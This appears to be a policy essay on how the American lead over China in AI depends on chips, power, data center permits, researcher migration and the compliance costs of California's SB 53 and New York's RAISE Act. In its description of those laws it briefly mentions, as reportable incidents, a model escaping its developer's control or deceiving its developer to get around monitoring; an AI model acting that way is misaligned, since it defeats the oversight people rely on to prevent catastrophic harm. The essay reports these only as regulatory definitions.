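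China runs short of chips long before it runs short of power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that the country has more than enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Cheap, plentiful power also lets Chinese developers use inefficient chips, an advantage that could become important around 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

### Permits and local moratoria

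State and local governments have begun to restrict data centers directly. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid and halted approvals until the audit was finished. Data centers made up about 90% of the 474 GW of connection requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The state's record demand is about 85 GW.

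BloombergNEF analysts thought the Texas halt put 20% of planned American data center capacity at risk of delay (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The order was milder than it first sounded. Regulators let the grid operator keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The first 300 projects still have to wait until mid-December (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

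Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centers, and regulators began reviewing them again in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On-site gas plants need state air permits, so the pause could affect developers trying to avoid the grid queue.

New York has a statewide moratorium, which TechSpot describes as broader than the Texas order. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risks, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

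Much of that capacity would never have been built anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that 311 GW of the more than 410 GW requested in Texas by April was "phantom" demand. They also argued that moratoria weren't a threat, because the places adopting them had almost no data centers. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. But they wrote in June, before Texas and Loudoun County acted, and their argument doesn't apply to those two places, which are among the country's most important data center locations.

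Permits and moratoria are also regulation, and they affect compute more directly than disclosure laws do. If the Texas order kept a fifth of a year's new American compute offline, it would shorten the lead by about half a month. The real effect should be smaller, since many of the projects weren't due this year and the audit should last less than five months. Disclosure laws don't stop developers from building, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that they cost developers little, so Sacks has a better case against data center bans than against disclosure laws.

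## Researchers: supply, movement and substitution for chips

China has more AI researchers and more electricity than the United States, according to Wang in Freedom Frequency. But many of the best Chinese researchers work for American companies and universities, and having many researchers may be of limited use without chips for their experiments.

### Where top researchers train and work

The best-known figures come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. It took a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and looked up where their 675 authors had studied and worked. It used the country of an author's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The institute repeated the study with authors from NeurIPS 2022, and Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report both sets of results in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

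| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |

The 2022 study doesn't give the share of Chinese authors who stayed in China, but it can be estimated from the table. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution also took a first degree in China, the share was 38% in 2019 (11 / 29) and somewhat under 60% in 2022. The true figure for 2019 was 37%, so the method seems to work. China was producing more top researchers and keeping a larger share of them.

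These studies are better evidence about published research than about frontier models. American developers keep most of their best methods private, so the people who build their models may publish little. Stanford HAI classed six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 as industry work, excluding papers that companies wrote with universities, down from 19 in 2022. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 papers in 2024 and Chinese institutions to 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

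### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. The observed 87% is close to the older rate in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, which found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

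Research on DeepSeek seems to show the opposite. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, to trace the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They added two more DeepSeek papers to the analysis in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
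|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 55% | 53.5% |
| At an American institution at some point | 24% | 30% |

In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. But someone who trained in America and stayed there would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper, so the sample consists mostly of people who returned to China or never left. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is much better for measuring how many stay, because it starts with researchers in the United States. The DeepSeek studies do provide good evidence that a Chinese company can build strong models with a staff trained mostly in China.

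OpenAlex also seems to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The 2025 study lists a children's hospital, a cancer center and Pfizer among the authors' American affiliations, and shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Mistakes like these mostly add foreign affiliations, so the share of authors who never left China is probably higher than the table shows.

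### What fell by 89%

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, but its chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall much more sharply than arrivals. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If arrivals then drop to 730 and departures stay the same, the net flow falls by 90%, though arrivals have fallen by only 27%.

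The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, data repositories and models. The net inflow of these people to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI calls these figures 12-month rolling averages, so they are probably people per month, or about 3,900 a year at the peak and 310 in 2025. The difference of about 3,600 people a year equals 1.6% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors whom Zeki counted in the United States.

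The percentages imply a monthly inflow of about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. The last year therefore accounts for about half of the decline since 2017, although The Next Web (2026) reported 80%.

Zeki identifies talent only outside China, so its figures can't show whether fewer Chinese researchers are coming or more are going home. The fall in the American inflow probably has more to do with India, whose net outflow shrank at the same time. Stanford HAI finds that both arrivals and departures have declined, so the fall doesn't mean that Americans are leaving in large numbers. Zeki may also miss recent moves by people who haven't yet published anything from their new country. LinkedIn, which counts a much broader group of people with AI skills or jobs, also finds that more of them move to the United States than leave.

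### Why researchers move

American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and stay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018, talk of banning Chinese students, and indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. The fee is about the price of two H200s with their share of a server, so a frontier developer could easily pay it for a researcher it wanted, but a university or small start-up might not be able to.

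Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that the United States has gained a great deal from Chinese students and researchers and would lose by closing itself off. According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston warn that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers. Security officials worry about what returning researchers take with them. That risk is real, but keeping students out also excludes those who would have stayed to work for American companies.

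China attracts researchers partly by offering work that used to require moving abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang write that China had few jobs at the frontier five or ten years ago, but that researchers can now train frontier models there and work in their own language. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology.

Beijing has meanwhile made it harder for some people to leave the country. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by InternetUA. iNews24 notes that China had long placed such limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies. On September 15, China introduced exit bans for people who officials think endanger its industrial or technological security, according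 to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval.

These limits could keep experienced people in China, but Bloomberg suggests that researchers with global ambitions may leave early in their careers in response. The limits could also discourage Chinese researchers in America from going home. The new rules also cover Chinese citizens at foreign companies, according to a Kyodo report carried by RYT9, though it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

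Pay and compute attract researchers to American companies, and Wang adds the chance to work with other talented people. The top five American developers have, on average, about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, so with equal staffs they could give each researcher about ten times as much for experiments. Export controls may therefore help American companies recruit, as well as limiting what Chinese researchers can do. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers move to get more compute.

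### Can researchers replace chips?

More researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and finding efficient designs. How much they could make up for depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Economists estimate it from how companies respond to prices. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips and companies then use 10% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 1.

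If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of useful work without more chips. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like the chips and electricity in the relaxation test.

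A standard formula turns the elasticity, e, into an amount of research. With compute C and researchers R both measured relative to an American developer, and equal weight on each:

research = (0.5 × C^p + 0.5 × R^p)^(1/p), where p = (e − 1) / e

The table applies this to a hypothetical Chinese developer with a tenth of the American developer's compute. The results for e = 1 and e = 0 are the formula's limits as e approaches those values.

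| Elasticity | Research with equally many researchers | Researchers needed to match the American developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 24% | no number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

#### Why the estimates conflict

The highest and lowest values in the table both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is 2.58 in the paper's first model, which compares researchers with raw compute. The second model compares researchers with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI model, and its estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

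The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls by 90% but the largest AI models need 100 times as much of it, one full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the first model, a company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute seems to be replacing researchers with a cheaper input. In the second, it is spending more on an input that has become more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't do without it.

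The second model better describes work that has to be tested at large scale, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Both models rest on only 27 yearly observations, and the staff figures include people who don't do research.

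The 0.7 figure comes from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used it as an example because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. An AI laboratory may work very differently from a factory, so the evidence doesn't settle whether researchers can replace chips. Researchers' wish for more compute doesn't settle it either, because extra chips make a researcher more productive in both of Whitfill and Wu's models.

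### When AI does part of the research

AI systems that can do a researcher's work turn chips into researchers:

effective researchers = people + compute running AI researchers / compute each one needs

Suppose an American developer has 1,000 researchers and a Chinese one has 2,000. The American developer sets aside 10,000 chips to run AI systems that do research, and the Chinese one sets aside 1,000. If it takes two chips to run an AI system that does the work of one researcher, the American developer has the equivalent of 6,000 researchers and the Chinese one 2,500. China's larger supply of human researchers would matter less as AI did more of the research.

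The effect on the pace of research again depends on the elasticity. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, if the elasticity is about 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around this limit, such as predicting large-scale results from small experiments and finding improvements that need no experiments at all. If researchers and chips are complements, these methods would be especially useful to a developer short of chips, so they might help China more than the United States.

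A large number of researchers, human or artificial, can also be hard to organize. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well developers can divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results.

AI doesn't yet seem to improve research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that both figures are very uncertain and that the effect has been getting stronger.

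### What more researchers would add

The relaxation test compares 10% more researchers with 10% more compute. Extra compute helps in two ways, because a developer can use it for experiments and for a larger training run. The next table shows estimates of how much each increase would shorten a Chinese developer's lag after a year. They again assume that the Chinese developer has a tenth of the American developer's compute and the same number of researchers. They also assume that methods improve tenfold a year, that this pace rises in proportion to the amount of research, and that the Chinese developer finds all its new methods itself.

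| Elasticity | 10% more researchers | 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 1 | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 0.7 | 0.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 0 | none | 1.1 months |

Adding researchers helps more than adding compute only at the highest elasticity, and then only slightly. Chinese developers also get many methods from other companies, so their own research matters less. If they found only half of their methods themselves, compute would help more than researchers in every row. Chips therefore remain China's binding constraint, and adding researchers would help much less than adding chips.

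An American developer has the balanced mix in the example, so 10% more researchers would add about 0.4 months to the lead and 10% more compute about 0.7, at any elasticity above zero. If the United States kept losing 3,600 net arrivals a year, after five years it would have about 8% fewer AI authors and inventors than it otherwise would. If frontier developers' staffs shrank in proportion, the lead would shrink by about a third of a month. The loss would probably be smaller, since these developers can outbid universities and smaller companies for the people who remain.

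Only a few researchers can lead a frontier project, but these estimates treat all researchers as interchangeable. DeepSeek credited 194 people in its R1 paper and named 18 as core contributors. Many of the others listed on its papers labeled data or worked on business and compliance. Only 31 people appear on all seven of the papers in the 2026 update, and ten of them have worked only in China.

One researcher's departure can therefore matter much more than the averages suggest. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot now makes the best open-weight models. But China might not have been much further behind without it, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was only slightly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max in April 2026. China already has several teams that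 can lead the development of such models, and another team would have to compete with them for the same chips.

An exceptional leader is probably worth more to an American developer than to a Chinese one, because the American developer can supply the compute to test that person's ideas at full scale. Such leaders are rare and hard to identify when they apply for a student visa. Yang came to the United States as a doctoral student, so a policy that admitted only established leaders would have excluded him.

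## What disclosure laws require and what they cost

A regulation can shorten the American lead by taking money, chips or staff time away from building models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are two of the main American laws aimed at frontier developers, and both rely on disclosure. Neither requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

### Which developers the laws cover

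Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. That much training cost about $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper by O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI. With all its chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the average top-five American developer would now pass the threshold in about 20 hours, and the average top-five Chinese developer in nine days.

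A developer's revenue therefore largely determines what the law requires of it. The heavier duties, and all the fines for breaking the disclosure rules, apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Neither law exempts Chinese companies. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If Alibaba offered a large enough model there, it could have to give the state the same documents as OpenAI does. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have to, because its revenue is far below $500 million.

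### What they have to do

Both laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework. According to the unofficial copy of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which, for example, a model gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

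Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but they must follow the framework they publish. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the results. They may black out trade secrets and details that would weaken security.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a very different version in March 2026. The second version copies most of California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in its guide *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

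| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review every year | Same |
| Report with each new model | At or before release | Same |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Normally every three months, to the state | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
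| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Incident reports should be rare. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model's weights are stolen or the developer loses control of it, if a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

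The first version of the RAISE Act would have cost developers more. It banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly independent audit and set fines of up to $30 million. The legislature dropped the ban and the audit and cut the fines by 90%.

New York is still building the office that will administer the law. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

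A large developer must register to operate a frontier model in New York, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the law, requires it only to provide names, addresses, major owners and contacts and to pay a share of the office's running costs. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

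Nobody has published a figure for those running costs. For comparison, O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that a proposed California board on children's use of AI would have cost the state $7.5–15 million a year. If New York's office cost as much and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1.5–3 million a year.

### What developers already did voluntarily

Both legislatures stated in their laws that the major developers were already creating, using and publishing safety frameworks. A developer can also meet the duty to report on each model with a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

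Disclosure laws probably hold back the American lead by less than their full list of requirements suggests, because developers would do some of the required work anyway. The relaxation test measures how much the lead would grow if a rule were removed, so it counts only the work that developers would then stop doing. They would probably keep testing their models for dangerous abilities, as they did before any law applied. They might stop sending California a summary every three months, registering in New York and running the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires for employees who see a danger.

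The laws also make voluntary promises binding, so a developer now risks a fine if it skips a test that its framework promised. Lawyers may want to review more engineering decisions as a result, or companies may write vaguer frameworks. The extra work falls unevenly, since both legislatures found some developers' earlier reporting inconsistent or insufficient.

### Alexander's estimate, checked against 2026 figures

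In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the effect on the American lead in compute, starting from two organizations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the yearly budgets of METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million) | $20 million |
| Allow for the higher salaries at AI companies | $25 million |
| Divide by the cost of training GPT-6, which Alexander put at $25–75 billion | 0.1% at most |
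| Multiply by ten for staff, complexity and delay | 1% |
| Add the same again for future safety rules | 2% |
| Reduce a tenfold lead in compute by 2% (10 / 1.02) | 9.8 to 1 |

Alexander guessed the budgets himself. The multiplier of ten came from people at AI companies. When he asked them whether the direct cost seemed right, they said most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay.

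His starting ratio of 10 to 1 still matches the best estimate from December 2026, but his training cost looks much too high. The top five American developers each have, on average, the equivalent of 1.37 million B300 chips. The H200 prices used earlier imply about $83,000 per chip, including a share of the server, or $114 billion in total. If the chips last six years, as Google expects of its own, they cost $19 billion a year before electricity and buildings. A training run that used a fifth of them for three months would cost about $1 billion. Testing at $25 million would then be 2.5% of the run's cost, or 25% with the multiplier of ten.

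The cost of testing should be compared with a year of compute rather than a single training run, because METR's and Apollo's budgets cover a whole year, in which they test several models. Testing then comes to 0.13% of the average developer's yearly compute bill ($25 million / $19 billion), close to Alexander's figure. OpenAI's share could be lower still, because its contract with Oracle alone will average $60 billion a year from 2027. Even if testing now cost ten times as much as Alexander assumed, the average share would be only 1.3%. His conclusion about direct costs therefore still holds, even though his estimate of the training cost is probably wrong.

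### From percentages to days

The lag formula can convert a cost into time. If compliance adds a share c to the cost of compute, the same budget buys 1 / (1 + c) as much, so:

days of lead lost = 365 × ln(1 + c) / (ln g + ln a)

As before, g is the yearly growth in compute and a is the yearly improvement in methods.

| Extra cost | Older values (g = 4, a = 3) | Current values (g = 3.5, a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
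| 0.1% | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 1.5 days | 1 day |
| 2% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 10 days |
| 17% | 23 days | 16 days |

Alexander uses a more generous conversion, counting a tenfold lead in compute as one to two years. By that rule, the 2% would mean losing three to six days. Under either conversion, the loss is a small part of a lead of three to nine months.

The table probably overstates the effect of costs in dollars. The largest American developers are limited more by chips and powered buildings than by money, so a bill of $25 million may not reduce their compute at all. Tests that run on scarce chips do reduce it, and compliance work can take researchers away from research. Moving 1% of an American developer's researchers to compliance would make the lead about a day shorter after a year, according to the estimates in the previous section.

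### Does compliance slow the whole company?

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, doesn't dispute the 1–2% figure, but he thinks a percentage of the budget is the wrong measure because nobody can separate compliance from the rest of the work. Engineers have to answer the evaluators' questions, wait for their results and change plans the lawyers dislike, so a company tries fewer ideas each month. He gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which he says slows the business by far more than its 2.5% share of the staff would suggest. Krishnan also suspects that more compliance work would put off the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire.

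Alexander answered that he had already counted this friction. The people he consulted had multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover complexity and delay, so adding more for coordination would count it twice. Krishnan replied that friction limits a company's speed and doesn't work like a tax.

The Facebook example doesn't show that Alexander's multiplier is too small. Multiplying the legal department's 2.5% by ten gives 25%, so the multiplier would be too small only if the lawyers reduced Facebook's output by more than a quarter. Krishnan doesn't estimate how much they reduce it.

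His distinction between a tax and a limit on speed is more important, because the delay caused by a speed limit keeps growing. A developer that permanently pays 1% more for compute stays about a day behind where it would have been, while one that does everything 1% more slowly loses almost four days every year.

| Slowdown | Lead lost after one year | Lead lost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 11 days |
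| 2.5% | 9 days | 27 days |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |

A lasting slowdown of 10% would therefore threaten the American lead within several years. The actual loss should be smaller than the table shows, because Chinese developers copy many American methods and would have fewer new ones to copy.

Compliance can become this expensive in some industries. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that nuclear quality rules add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in a power plant. They also cite the bank HSBC, which spent about a quarter of its American operating budget on preventing financial crime in the mid-2010s. But those rules specify in detail how to build a plant or check a customer, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to document their practices and then follow them.

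#### Evidence that could decide between them

Internal company records would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether Krishnan or Alexander is right. If Krishnan is right, the time between the end of training and release should have grown after January 2026, and researchers should have run fewer experiments per month. If Alexander is right, neither should have changed much, and compliance budgets should have risen slightly.

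A simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 could mislead because AI tools and chip supplies also changed during that time. A better test would compare developers that published little before SB 53 with those that already published full reports. The first group had to change the most, so if the law slows development, it should have slowed them more. Another test would follow companies as their revenue passes $500 million, because their duties increase while the technology stays the same.

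None of this evidence is public, and the little evidence that is public doesn't point to a large slowdown. The faster progress Amodei reported came in the summer of 2026, well into SB 53's first year. This is weak evidence against Krishnan, because faster tools could have hidden some of the slowdown from the law. The major developers also met many of the duties before 2026, so their normal pace could already have included the slowdown Krishnan describes. In that case, repealing the laws wouldn't remove it.

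### What the next round of rules might cost

Alexander's second 1% covered the rules he expected safety advocates to ask for next, mainly independent audits and chips that report their location. Krishnan objects that regulation tends to ratchet up, because each set of sensible rules creates an apparatus that then expands.

New York weakened the RAISE Act in March 2026, before it took effect, but by November a stricter second version had been proposed. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would require independent audits, give regulators more authority over how developers build models and possibly limit the computing resources they use. Governor Kathy Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. Even without a new law, New York's regulator can consider additional reporting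 requirements.

Alexander predicted the audits, and 1% is a reasonable guess for them. He didn't predict limits on compute, which could have a much larger effect. A limit that halved American developers' compute would shorten the lead by 2.3 months, about 35 times as much as the 2% in his estimate would. His figure therefore works for disclosure and auditing, but not for every rule described as a safety measure.

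### Ways that safety rules could lengthen the lead

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that it is too early to know whether safety rules shorten or lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and to follow through. If a Chinese developer stole the best American model, the American lead would disappear. If the rules shorten the lead by two days and a theft would erase eight months of it, the rules would make up for the two-day loss by lowering the yearly chance of a theft by about one percentage point.

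Krishnan replies that developers already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to explain Chinese progress. SB 53 also sets no minimum security standard, so it probably has almost no effect on a careful company, though it may have more on a careless one.

The case for chips that report their location is better. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If location tags had kept out a tenth of those chips, the American lead would be three or four days longer. By Alexander's 1% estimate, the tags and audits together would shorten it by about one day. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires location tags.

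### How reliable are estimates of paperwork?

Governments usually estimate compliance costs by guessing how many hours a form or assessment will take. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, compared official guesses for three rules with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which he asked to act as compliance officers. Two of the rules came from California's privacy law and apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. The third, which the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration, would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every three months.

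| Hours per company in the first year | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the privacy risks of using personal data | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Let consumers opt out of automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Report large models and clusters | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude) and 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official figures are probably too low. For later years, the models' estimates all support this. Officials expected the privacy assessment to take 18–36 hours a year after the first year, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240 hours. The first-year results are less consistent. ChatGPT's ranges for both privacy rules start below the official figures, and its estimate for the reporting rule is also below the official one.

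The models' answers are also guesses, and nobody compared them with the hours a company actually worked. On the reporting rule, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic". He also cites a Government Accountability Office review of official estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

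The 333-hour figure also assumes that 15 companies would have to report. Rinehart divided the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 total hours by 15, the most companies the department expected to report. If only five had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

These disagreements hardly matter for a frontier developer. The 1,140 hours Claude estimated would cost about $115,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers. The highest outside estimate Rinehart found, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, was $815,500 a year. An average top-five American developer would spend that much on chips in about 23 minutes, and the cost would shorten its lead by six minutes according to the lag formula.

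### The 17 percent figure

Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) give a much larger figure in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a commentary for Fortune, where they write that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. They cite only "industry estimates" and name no study, so readers can't check which companies, laws or systems the figure covers. Both work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

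The 17% figure can't plausibly describe what SB 53 costs a frontier developer. For an average top-five American developer, 17% of a year's compute bill is $3.2 billion, which is about 130 times Alexander's testing budget and would pay for nearly 13,000 compliance staff at $250,000 each. Even a cost that large would shorten the lead by only 16 days, by the current values in the conversion table.

Richardson and Tanenblatt write mainly about other companies. One example is PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per project and later closed. Another is a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules on record-keeping in California, impact assessments in Colorado and bias audits in New York City. None of these rules addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models.

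### Small firms and users

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they hurt small firms more. Richardson and Tanenblatt put the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity rules for a small business at nearly $16,000 a year. That is 1.6% of a firm's revenue if it takes in $1 million, and 0.003% if it takes in $500 million. They also cite Harvard researchers who found that tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs could turn a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. That 20-point drop implies that compliance already took 10% of the start-up's revenue, so the example describes a firm under unusually heavy rules.

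SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid this problem through their revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a short report and disclose critical incidents, but the fines for failing to do so don't apply to it. The main uncertainty is whether companies that adapt someone else's model count as frontier developers. Cooley advises firms that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they do.

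Laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024 affect many more organizations. As Scott Alexander described the law on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, a school, hospital or employer that used AI in a decision would have to assess the system for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, explain how the system worked and let them appeal. Alexander fears that some small organizations would never adopt AI under such rules, and that large companies with good lawyers would take over some markets.

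Rinehart treats California's official cost estimates as a lower bound for laws such as Colorado's. The estimates are $6,768 for a privacy risk assessment in the first year and $21,874 to $32,810 for letting consumers opt out of automated decisions. Together, these costs would add 29–40% to a business's $100,000 annual AI budget. In later years, when the work takes 15–30% as much time, they would add 4–12%. An overhead of 17% is therefore believable for a small user of AI, but not for OpenAI.

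Evidence from Europe suggests that such costs can drive products off the market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the European Union's privacy law led to the removal of about a third of the apps on Google's store.

Laws of this kind could shorten the lead in models by reducing developers' revenue, but the effect would probably be small. If a developer lost 5% of its revenue and bought 5% fewer new chips as a result, its lead would shrink by about four days. The direct effect of the disclosure laws is even smaller.

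The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weaker for frontier developers. New York copied California's definitions, and the law firm Cooley thinks a developer can largely use one compliance program for both states. Both states also let their regulators accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. This could change as more states act, and an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

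### Will AI do the paperwork?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make much of this work cheap. Future systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, compile reports, follow changes in the law, train employees and write to regulators. Work that needs a physical presence, such as guarding a data center, would remain expensive. The two generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim.

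One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", clauses that would delay a regulation until AI could handle most of the compliance work at a low enough price. A legislature could then pass a law early without burdening companies before the tools were ready. But a dangerous ability might appear before compliance became cheap enough for the regulation to take effect.

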